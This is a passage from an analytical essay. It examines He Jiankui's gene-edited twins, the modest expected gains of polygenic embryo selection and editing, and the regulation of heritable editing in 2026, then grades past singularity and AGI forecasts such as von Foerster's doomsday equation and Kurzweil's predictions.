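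Nana ended up with two altered copies of CCR5, while Lulu had one normal copy and one missing 15 letters. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so that deletion removes five amino acids from the protein and leaves the rest of the gene readable. The shortened receptor might still work, might fail or might do something new, and there was no population of healthy carriers to learn from. Lulu's normal copy still left her open to HIV infection.

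An edited embryo may also be a mosaic, with different edits in different cells, because the editing tool can keep cutting DNA after the embryo has begun to divide. A clinic can test only a few cells before it transfers an embryo to the womb, so finding no unwanted edits in those cells doesn't rule them out in the others. Twelve of the 19 edited embryos that He Jiankui reported on still contained unedited copies of CCR5.

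The tool can also cut in the wrong place, causing mutations called off-target changes. He Jiankui looked for them by sequencing the genomes of single cells. Wang and Yang objected that no reliable method existed for this, because a laboratory has to copy a single cell's DNA many times before reading it, and the copying introduces errors that look like mutations. He also sequenced a line of stem cells from one edited embryo, but a proper comparison required several lines from edited and unedited embryos. To find out whether people could do without CCR5, he had examined four tissues and run two simple behavioural tests in mice that lacked the gene.

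Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, list informed consent among the principles of research ethics that He Jiankui breached. An embryo can't consent, so the parents had to, and their consent meant little unless they understood that they could have uninfected children without editing. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment* notes that crucial details of the procedures, the financial connections and the institutional support have never become public.

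On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, the offence was illegal medical practice, since none of the three defendants was licensed to practise as a doctor. One co-defendant received two years and the other a suspended term of eighteen months.

He Jiankui is a very clear example of someone who names a danger and doesn't act on it. In a lecture he put online in July 2017, he urged researchers to go slowly and warned that "a single case of failure might kill the entire field". He closed with a picture of Jesse Gelsinger, who had died in an early gene therapy trial.

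### How advocates of enhancement reacted

Julian Savulescu (2018), whose case for moral enhancement Sorgner rejected, called the experiment "monstrous" in *Press Statement* and compared it to Russian roulette. The embryos had been healthy, and he thought the editing exposed them to a risk of cancer and other genetic disease for no real benefit. He might have been expected to defend the experiment, because in 2001 he had proposed "procreative beneficence", the principle that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one they expect to have the best life.

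Savulescu wrote *The Fundamental Ethical Flaw in Jiankui He's Alleged Gene Editing Experiment* to explain an earlier post that had puzzled readers. He objects to the design of the trial, not to gene editing as such. He compares the case to that of Gelsinger, who had a mild form of a metabolic disorder and could have expected a normal lifespan. The researchers in that trial had chosen adults with the mild form because adults could consent. Savulescu argued at the time that they should have started with infants who had the severe form, which kills in the first year, because those infants had far less to lose. By the same reasoning, the first edited embryos to become children should be ones with a genetic disorder that would otherwise kill them very early in life.

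The condemnation is consistent with his earlier principle. Choosing among embryos does not expose the chosen one to any new danger, whereas editing puts at risk a particular embryo that might have been fine without it. If parents should aim for the child with the best expected life, they have no reason to accept a large risk for a negligible benefit.

Others on the same side also condemned the experiment but worried about an overreaction. ITIF (2018), a think tank that favours rapid innovation, called He Jiankui's actions wrong and technically inept, but said it would be a mistake to slow gene editing because of them. Wang and Yang also wanted laboratory work on embryos to continue.

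These reactions are evidence against the charge that advocates dismiss the dangers, but the evidence is limited because He Jiankui was easy to disown. He had broken the rules, gained nothing for the children and embarrassed the field. How advocates handle the dangers of interventions they want to succeed is more revealing.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already influence their children's genes without gene editing. A clinic that has created several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and rank the embryos by polygenic score. To build such a score, researchers compare the genomes of large numbers of people and estimate how strongly each common variant is associated with a trait or disease. They then add up a person's variants, weighted by those estimates. A typical variant changes height by about a millimetre or less, but Visscher and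 colleagues report that a score built from about 12,000 places in the genome has a standard deviation of around 4 centimetres.

The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo depends on the number of embryos and the spread of their scores. Siblings vary less than strangers, so the spread within one family is the population's spread divided by the square root of two, or about 2.8 centimetres for height. The best of five draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten lies 1.54 above it. Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos would therefore add about 3.3 centimetres to the child's expected height compared with picking at random, and choosing from ten would add about 4.4. These figures assume that the chosen embryo leads to a birth and that the score predicts height as well within families as between them.

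If a score explained 5 per cent of the variation in IQ, the same arithmetic would give a gain of just under 3 points from choosing among five embryos and a little under 4 from choosing among ten. Going from ten to twenty would add less than one point.

In 2019 Karavani and colleagues published a paper in *Cell* whose title says that such screening "has limited utility". Visscher and colleagues cite it for the estimate that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation. That number depends heavily on how well the score predicts the trait. On the reasoning above, a couple would need roughly 20,000 embryos if the score explained an eighth of the variation, and about 70 with the current score for height, which is still far more than they can expect from IVF.

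Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* that the benefit of screening embryos for disease depends heavily on how a clinic uses the scores. It might discard only the embryos with alarming scores, or always transfer the one with the lowest risk. Geneticists commonly assume that everyone has some liability to a given disease, that liability follows a bell curve, and that people beyond some threshold fall ill. If a disease affects one person in a hundred and a score explains 7 per cent of the variation in liability, choosing the lowest-risk embryo out of five would cut the child's risk to about one in two hundred. A company could truthfully advertise that it had halved the risk, and a sceptic could reply that 199 couples in every 200 had paid for nothing. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What's the use?*,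 a commentary on the work of Lencz and colleagues, emphasise how few benefits the modelling predicts.

Even these modest gains may not materialise. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* lists low predictive power and uneven performance across populations and environments among the screening's limitations. *Foretelling the Future* adds that the method is experimental and that most of the data come from modelling, not from children born after screening. Clinics in some countries nevertheless offer it, and some companies already rank embryos for IQ and height.

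The most likely danger here is that parents will pay for the technology and build hopes on it when it does very little. Savulescu's principle still holds, since a small expected improvement is still an improvement, but anyone who hoped that selection would soon produce posthumans has badly overestimated it.

### Editing many variants at once

Visscher, Savulescu and colleagues considered what might happen if doctors could edit many variants in one embryo. For each of five common diseases, they assumed a lifetime risk, took up to ten variants strongly associated with the disease, and calculated the risk for people with two copies of the protective version of every variant.

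| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Projected risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The calculation uses the threshold model. If a risk variant has frequency *p* and each copy raises liability by *β*, an average person carries 2*p* copies, so removing them all lowers liability by 2*pβ*. The new risk is 1 − Φ(*t* + Σ2*pβ*), where *t* is the threshold, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the sum runs over the edited variants. For diabetes, a risk of 10 per cent puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. A risk of 0.2 per cent puts it 2.88 above, so the ten edits together must lower liability by 1.6 standard deviations. The gains are largest where a protective variant is rare, because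 almost everyone then has two copies of the risk variant to replace.

A single edit would often do less than readers might infer from the table. Replacing the APOE ε4 variant, the best-known genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's, would lower the lifetime risk from 5 to 2.9 per cent. Clinics can already select embryos without ε4, which would lower the risk to 3.2 per cent.

The paper itself gives many of the reasons to doubt its projections. They assume that every variant associated with a disease causes it, although researchers have confirmed very few causal variants. A variant may only be near the causal one on the chromosome, in which case editing it would not help and might do harm. If the two top-ranked variants for heart disease turned out not to be causal, the projected fold reduction in risk would shrink by about 70 per cent. Nobody can yet make this many precise edits in an embryo,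 and Visscher and colleagues think it may take about thirty years. They also calculate that off-target changes, if frequent, could substantially reduce the health and fertility of the people edited.

Another weakness is that the model adds up effects that researchers measured separately. By the paper's estimate, about one person in two billion has all ten protective variants against Alzheimer's. At most a handful of people therefore have the combination, and nobody has identified them, so researchers can't examine them to find out whether it is safe. Visscher and colleagues suggest restricting editing to combinations that already occur naturally, which would be a sensible precaution if researchers could find the people who have them.

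Somatic gene editing may also make it unnecessary to edit or select embryos. It changes cells in a patient's body without affecting eggs or sperm, and regulators in Britain and the United States have approved a somatic CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease. If somatic editing became cheap and safe, people could decide as adults whether to edit their own genes, which would also answer Habermas's complaint about authorship.

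The paper also acknowledges the social risk. It finds that editing would increase inequality in disease risk at first and reduce it only once more than half the population had edited genomes, which gives some numerical support to Fukuyama's worry about unequal access. Overall, the paper names dangers well, but people will remember the table, which leaves out the danger that better tools will not remove.

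### Pleiotropy and the evolutionary test

Pleiotropy means that one gene has several effects, so an edit can go exactly as planned in every cell and still harm the child by changing the gene's other effects. Mosaicism and off-target changes, by contrast, are failures of the editing tool and may disappear as it improves.

Visscher and colleagues call pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, the norm in genetics. For example, the CCR5 receptor helps to direct immune cells, and studies have found that mice without it are more vulnerable to West Nile virus and genital herpes. The APOE ε4 variant increases the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces diarrhoea in childhood and may protect the developing brain. Visscher and colleagues add that variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection has been removing them and that a large deliberate change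 is therefore likely to be harmful on average.

Transhumanists had thought about this well before 2018. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test put the burden of proof on opponents of enhancement. Two years later, *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gave supporters a comparable burden by proposing that anyone considering an enhancement first ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

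They allow three kinds of good answer. Two are Bostrom and Ord's replies to Fukuyama, that conditions have changed and that evolution favoured reproduction over happiness. The third is that evolution could not have produced some traits, because they need materials that living things can't make, several mutations that are useless until they occur together, or more time than evolution has had.

An advocate who appeals to the difference between what promotes reproduction and what promotes happiness has to explain how the enhancement would reduce reproductive success and why the benefit justifies that. If he can't think of any such reduction, Bostrom and Sandberg say, he should suspect that he has missed something, possibly a serious side effect. They compare this to a warning flag that comes down only when there is a plausible explanation.

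One explanation for why most people still have a working CCR5 gene is that HIV spread widely among humans only in the twentieth century, so evolution has had little time to respond. That is reasonable for HIV, but it ignores what the receptor does against other infections. Disabling the gene would be a good trade for someone with a high risk of HIV and little exposure to those infections, but there was no reason to think the twins would be in that position. The other two explanations don't help. Parents and evolution both favour resistance to infection, and evolution was able to disable the gene, as it did in the ancestors of many Europeans.

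Those Europeans with Δ32 are generally healthy, which reduces the concern somewhat, since losing the receptor can't be disastrous everywhere. But the concern should have remained, because He Jiankui did not reproduce Δ32, and Wang and Yang point out that nobody had identified a Chinese person with two copies of it. A transhumanist who had applied the movement's own published test in 2018 would have advised against the experiment, even if the editing had worked perfectly.

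The case for editing out APOE ε4 is stronger. Its apparent protection against childhood diarrhoea matters much less where there is clean water and good medical care, so in rich countries the trade-off may well have changed. Its possible benefit to the developing brain is more troubling, because brain development matters at least as much now as it did for our ancestors. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest keeping ε4 for its early benefits and removing or silencing it later in life, which a permanent edit to an embryo can't do.

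The test has an obvious weakness: evolutionary stories are easy to invent. Someone who badly wants an enhancement can usually think of a reason why our ancestors lacked it, and the enhancement can pass on a false story as easily as on a true one. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that an enhancement may pass the test and still fail. Their test is most useful for deciding what to check in the laboratory, and so far very little can be checked for combinations of ten variants.

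### Companies, moratoriums and the law in 2026

Gene-editing tools have improved a good deal since 2018. The older form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, which can make human embryos lose a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer form, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In June 2026 a team under Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, reported base editing in early embryos with no detectable damage to the chromosomes. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that the researchers themselves called clinical use premature. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Amander Clark, a biologist in Los Angeles, who had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier and now thinks it could become possible.

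Several companies had already started by then. *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, a report by the science magazine Undark, describes a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 where about 100 scientists, investors and would-be parents discussed modifying embryos to prevent disease and to make people smarter and stronger. It names three start-ups that hope to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a quarrel between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York.

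NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin is testing its editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Tie says that safety must come first, that she is interested only in healthy children, and that it would be unethical not to pursue the research if it can be made safe. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, doubts that such companies are honest about their motives and thinks their real business is improving babies. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist in London, fears that Origin will rush, make a mistake and set the field back. He Jiankui expressed the same fear in 2017.

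Whatever her motives, Tie's priorities differ from the ones Savulescu and his co-authors recommend. They would begin with single-gene disorders that kill in early childhood, such as Tay-Sachs disease, then move to severe childhood conditions, then to incurable adult ones such as Huntington's. Only after that would they consider adult diseases that doctors can partly prevent or treat, and their examples include familial adenomatous polyposis, which causes bowel cancer. One of the couples who donated embryos to Origin has exactly this condition in the family. The wife lost most of her large intestine at 13, and repeated rounds of IVF have produced one embryo without the mutation, which she miscarried. Their wish for editing is easy to understand, but on the advocates' own ladder they would have to wait. (They have also invested in the company.)

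In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) cites unproven safety, no compelling medical need, and a lack of ethical agreement and adequate regulation. The signatories wanted stronger legal bans, no funding or academic credit for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to the necessary equipment. They repeated the call that November, and *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated it the following August. An earlier proposal, published in *Nature* in 2019 after the He Jiankui affair, would have let countries proceed once they had met certain conditions, and it divided scientists.

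The signatories have an interest in the matter because their members develop somatic treatments, which compete with embryo editing and would suffer from another scandal. They may still be right about safety, and their view is close to that of Savulescu, who also thinks it is too early. He and the signatories disagree more about medical need. Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disorder can look for an unaffected embryo, but a few will never get one, and under a moratorium they would have to give up having healthy children of their own because others are cautious. But a ten-year pause on polygenic editing would make almost no difference, since its own proponents don't expect the technology for about thirty years.

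The law is already close to what the moratorium's supporters want. Hunt counts 70 countries that prohibit heritable editing, including most of Europe. The United States forbids it indirectly, because Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from even considering trials with gene-edited embryos. Tie hopes to persuade Congress to change this. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the legal scholar Henry Greely, reports that China tightened its law after the scandal. He Jiankui is out of prison and still doing gene-editing research, without the government's support.

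National bans may not be enough. R. Alta Charo, a law professor who advises governments and companies, told NPR that she expects "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules. Visscher, Savulescu and their colleagues cite a survey in which 64 per cent of people in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. They warn that governments might feel pressure to allow such editing for fear of falling behind. Their warning gives a reason to think that regulation would fail, which is part of what Fukuyama's slippery-slope argument lacked.

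## Dated predictions of the singularity and how they turned out

Polygenic editing may be decades away. Forecasters of the singularity have often named nearer dates, some of which have passed. Critics tend to cite the failed forecasts as evidence that the whole subject, including its dangers, is fantasy. Whether the failures support that conclusion depends on why each forecast failed.

### The doomsday equation

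The most exact date comes from a paper on human population growth. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on about that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They expected technology to keep everyone fed, so people would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

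Ecologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it fills its space, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people were different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population could organise better against hunger and disease, so its growth rate would rise with its size, making the growth hyperbolic.

The authors took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve of this type that fitted them best:

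N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. In 2000, for example, the time left was 26.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 26.0, and dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives a population of 6.9 billion.

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population |
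|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

In *Doomsday Friday* (2026), the political scientist Roger Pielke calls the formula's performance over its first three decades impressive. Professional demographers did worse, and Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports the economist Javier Birchenall's finding that conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s were repeatedly too low. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

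By then the theory had already failed, as the growth rate would have shown. The formula implies an annual growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is about 1.5 per cent in 1963 and 14 per cent in 2020. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* puts the actual rate at over 2 per cent in 1963, its peak, and under 1 per cent by 2020. The actual rate fell below the one the formula required at some point in the 1970s, but the population was already above the formula's curve and stayed above it until about 1993. Anyone who checked only the total population would have kept trusting the theory for about twenty years after it failed.

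Population growth stopped following von Foerster's curve because people had fewer children. According to the US Census Bureau's *World Population Growth Rates*, falling death rates pushed growth up until the early 1960s, and it then fell because of later marriage and better contraception. Pielke also cites rising incomes, schooling and the move to cities. Von Foerster was right that cooperation would keep more people alive, but he had assumed that people who could raise more children would do so. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, notes that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births.

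The population curve could not have continued, because by mid-2025 the population would have had to double in less time than a pregnancy takes.

Von Foerster probably did not expect doomsday in 2026, a view Rocha (2026) shares in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the paper gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. The historian Alan MacEachern, who has read von Foerster's papers, notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. MacEachern reads von Foerster's article as an argument that a species clever enough to escape famine and disease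 must limit its own numbers on purpose.

Von Foerster's paper is a better example of how extrapolation can go wrong than of failed prophecy. Its forecast was conditional, and the authors suggested how to keep the condition from being met, by cutting the average family to just over two children. Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook temporary features of his own period for permanent ones. He points out that someone in 200 BC who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

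### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

The American historian Henry Adams had extrapolated technology in the same way much earlier. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he inferred a general law of acceleration from the doubling of coal output. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

In 1993 Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It had not arrived by 2023, but 2030 is still a few years away. Unlike most forecasters, he also said what to expect if the singularity was not coming. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer manage the complexity of the designs. Clock speeds did stall at about that time, but manufacturers kept adding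 parallel processors, which run neural networks well.

The source of Vinge's window is less clear. Fisher and Severini observe that in 1983 Vinge was more certain that the singularity would happen than of how it would happen, and that he called the technical process unimportant. A forecaster who doesn't know how something will happen has little basis for estimating when it will, so Vinge's dates are best read as an informed guess.

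Kurzweil bases his dates on a theory he calls the "law of accelerating returns". Any single technology, such as the vacuum tube, improves exponentially for a while and then levels off. Kurzweil argues that a new technology then takes over and builds on the last, so the overall trend remains exponential. In 1999 he used this theory to predict that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer will pass a Turing test by then, meaning that judges who question it in writing will be unable to tell it from a person. The bet's rules require two-hour interviews. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, but their conversations lasted five minutes.

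Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045, and he derived it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) roughly as follows:

1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and there are about 10¹⁰ people, so all human brains together perform about 10²⁶.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which will buy 10³⁵.
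4. Machine intelligence created in that one year will therefore be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

The calculation makes the large assumption that computing power is equivalent to intelligence. It also depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing by about 2020, so his second step requires a ten-billion-fold improvement in 25 years, or a doubling every nine months. In 2022, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power per dollar of graphics processors, the chips used for AI, was doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, the improvement would take more than eighty years.

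AI has come much closer to Kurzweil's schedule than the price of computing has, largely because companies spent far more money and found more efficient algorithms. If a machine passes the Turing test by 2029, Kurzweil's prediction will have come true partly for reasons he did not give.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil is unusual in having made enough dated predictions to grade. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has chapters describing life in 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded the 2009 chapter himself, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his count, 86 per cent were entirely or essentially correct.

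Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, organised an independent grading of the same chapter. He divided it into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from true to false. About 42 per cent of their judgements were "true" or "weakly true", about 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. Armstrong thought this was quite good for predictions made ten years ahead.

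The gap between 86 and 42 per cent exists partly because Kurzweil graded himself generously, counting predictions that he expected to come true a little late as "essentially correct". Many of the predictions, such as the one that cables are disappearing, are also vague enough to be judged either way. Others are specific enough to check, such as his prediction that in 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer, which was plainly wrong.

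Neither percentage is strong evidence of skill without a baseline. Anyone in 1999 could have predicted that computers would be smaller and more often portable. Many of the predictions also depend on the same few trends, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions did worse. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers judge 105 of his statements about 2019, and more than half of their judgements were an unqualified "false". But grading on a fixed date can't distinguish a prediction that is late from one that will never come true. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would be starting relationships with automated personalities, as companions, teachers and lovers. That would have sounded absurd in 2009, but such relationships are commonplace in 2026.

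Kurzweil generally predicts the direction of technology well, but his dates tend to be early and he grades his own predictions much too generously. The generous grading matters most to whether he underweights the dangers, because someone who believes he is right 86 per cent of the time is likely to be overconfident in his other forecasts, including that the outcome will be good.

### S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis criticizes the theory behind the singularity rather than the predicted dates. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and other papers, he argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, and that apparent exponentials are the early parts of S-curves. Kurzweil had used Modis's list of milestones in the history of life and technology as evidence of acceleration, so the dispute is partly over Modis's own data.

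The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which a quantity *x* grows by *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*) per unit of time, where *K* is the ceiling. When *x* is 5 per cent of the ceiling, it is still growing 95 per cent as fast as an exponential would. Real data are rarely accurate enough to reveal a difference that small, so people in the early part of an S-curve usually can't tell they are on one. For example, no one could have told from world population figures before 1960 that growth was about to slow.

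Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one levels off, another takes over. This has been true of computing for a century, from mechanical relays to microchips. That record doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready each time, and the sequence as a whole might level off too.

Modis is probably right that the curve will bend, but he doesn't show when. The S-curve he fitted to his own milestones implied that the pace of major change peaked around the end of the twentieth century. Progress in AI since then doesn't fit well with that peak, although his milestones include developments as major as agriculture, and it is too early to say whether AI belongs among them.

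The argument gives even less reason to discount the danger. A ceiling on machine intelligence would make AI safe only if it were low enough, and there is no reason to expect it to lie near the human level. The growth of grey goo would also follow an S-curve, since it would stop when the goo ran out of material to consume.

### Sixty years of predictions about AI

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from 1950. Of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, more than a third placed it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, and found no sign of this pattern.

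Forecasters benefit from predicting about twenty years ahead, which is soon enough to make the subject seem urgent but far enough away that nobody will check while the result matters to their careers. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1985 they were still far from able to do so.

Armstrong and Sotala also made an error in reporting that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, a result critics still cite. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, pointed out that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and they agreed with her correction.

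The paper's explanation for poor forecasts doesn't depend on that result. Experts develop good judgment when they get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no feedback until it is too late to learn from it. This is a reason to distrust confident dates from anybody, including people who say that AI is a century away.

### The sceptics' record

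Sceptics' predictions are harder to check because they seldom include dates. When they do, they can be as wrong as the enthusiasts' predictions. In 1997, after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go, but it happened 19 years later.

The best-known sceptical essay is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They accepted that the singularity might happen one day, but argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because programmers would first need a deep scientific understanding of how human thought works. They expected progress towards that understanding to slow down, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go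 further. They called this the "complexity brake". They thought that at the end of the century people would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

It is too early to judge that date, but not the reasoning behind it. Allen and Greaves were right that hardware alone would not be enough. They seem to have been wrong that understanding the mind had to come first. Engineers trained large neural networks on vast amounts of text and produced systems that write, program and prove theorems, even though neuroscience is still far from a complete account of thought. The complexity brake may be real in brain science, but AI researchers found a way around it.

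Panels of forecasters have made similar errors with better methods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting current affairs. Participants predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The median forecast was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among specialists in AI. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the specialists had put it at 8.6 per cent.

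Benchmarks are easier than jobs because the problems are well defined and someone can check the answers. Forecasts about machines in the physical world have often overestimated progress. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year, but it did not. The record therefore supports the narrower conclusion that careful forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would learn to do difficult intellectual tasks on a computer. Those tasks matter most for Good's argument, since AI research consists largely of them.

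### Current dates for AGI

Estimates still span most of a century. The table compares Kurzweil's date with estimates from three groups: users of the forecasting website Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute's panels, and 2,778 AI researchers whom Grace and her colleagues surveyed in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All the dates except Kurzweil's are central estimates.

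| Forecaster | When asked | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Kurzweil | since 1999 | AI matches human intelligence | 2029 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI | 2032 |
| AI researchers | late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Superforecasters | spring 2026 | AI beats leading professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047 |
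| Institute's experts | spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers | late 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |

Much of the range comes from different definitions of AGI. Metaculus's weaker version requires a system to pass several written tests and play an old video game, while the stronger one also requires it to assemble a model car. The Institute's dates assume that AGI will arrive before 2100, and its median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance.

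Definitions don't fully explain the 69-year gap between the answers to the survey's two questions, which mean nearly the same thing because an occupation is a collection of tasks. The gap suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view and gave whichever answer the wording brought to mind. Their answers can also change quickly. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before.

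Even a good model might not narrow the range of predicted dates. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) modify a hyperbolic model of self-improving software so that improvements arrive at random times. The model then gives a spread of dates instead of a single date, and the uncertainty does not shrink relative to the time remaining as the explosion gets closer. They stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

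### What a missed date says about danger

Pielke recalls an earthquake forecast that got the date wrong even though the danger was real. Seismologists gave a 95 per cent probability that an earthquake would strike Parkfield, California, within a period ending in 1993. The earthquake did not come until 2004, but anyone who had decided in 1994 that the fault was harmless would have been wrong.

The population forecast failed in a different way. Population growth slowed, so the danger from it shrank. When a date passes without the predicted event, we should ask whether the cause of the danger has gone or is only taking longer. Simon's date passed because AI was harder to build than he thought, which doesn't make a superintelligence any safer if someone builds one. His error and the many like it do give some reason to doubt the next twenty-year prediction.

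Predicting the date correctly would not show that the outcome will be good. If Kurzweil wins his bet in 2029, he will have been right about what machines can do. His hope that people will merge happily with them is a separate prediction, and his record of predicting speech recognition and portable computers is little evidence for it.

Timing affects how much preparation a danger deserves now, but how people treat the uncertainty matters more here than which date is right. In 1997 forecasters told the city of Grand Forks, North Dakota, to expect its river to crest at 49 feet. Residents felt reassured because they had coped with 48.8 feet in 1979. The river reached 54 feet and caused $2 billion of damage. Pielke notes that the forecast was off by about 10 per cent, which was normal, but nobody had explained the margin of error. The AI researchers' date of 2047 could mislead people in the same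 way, because the same survey gave a 10 per cent chance that the machines would arrive by 2027. Anyone who accepts that survey and thinks the machines would be dangerous is underweighting the danger if they plan only for the 2040s.

Early warnings can also do harm, but some have done enough good to justify it. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), which reports on a Vienna conference marking von Foerster's date, cites acid rain and the ozone layer as cases where alarm led governments to act. It also reports a fear that frightening predictions attract investment by advertising AI's power.

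The fear of overpopulation did serious harm. India sterilised millions of people during its state of emergency in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure or by force, and China introduced its one-child policy around 1980. Both policies came more than a decade after the world's population growth rate peaked in 1963. Both governments were acting on the worry that von Foerster's paper expressed, though the paper did not cause either policy.

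## The intelligence explosion argument and the case against it

I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He got the date wrong, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on it. In 1965 he argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
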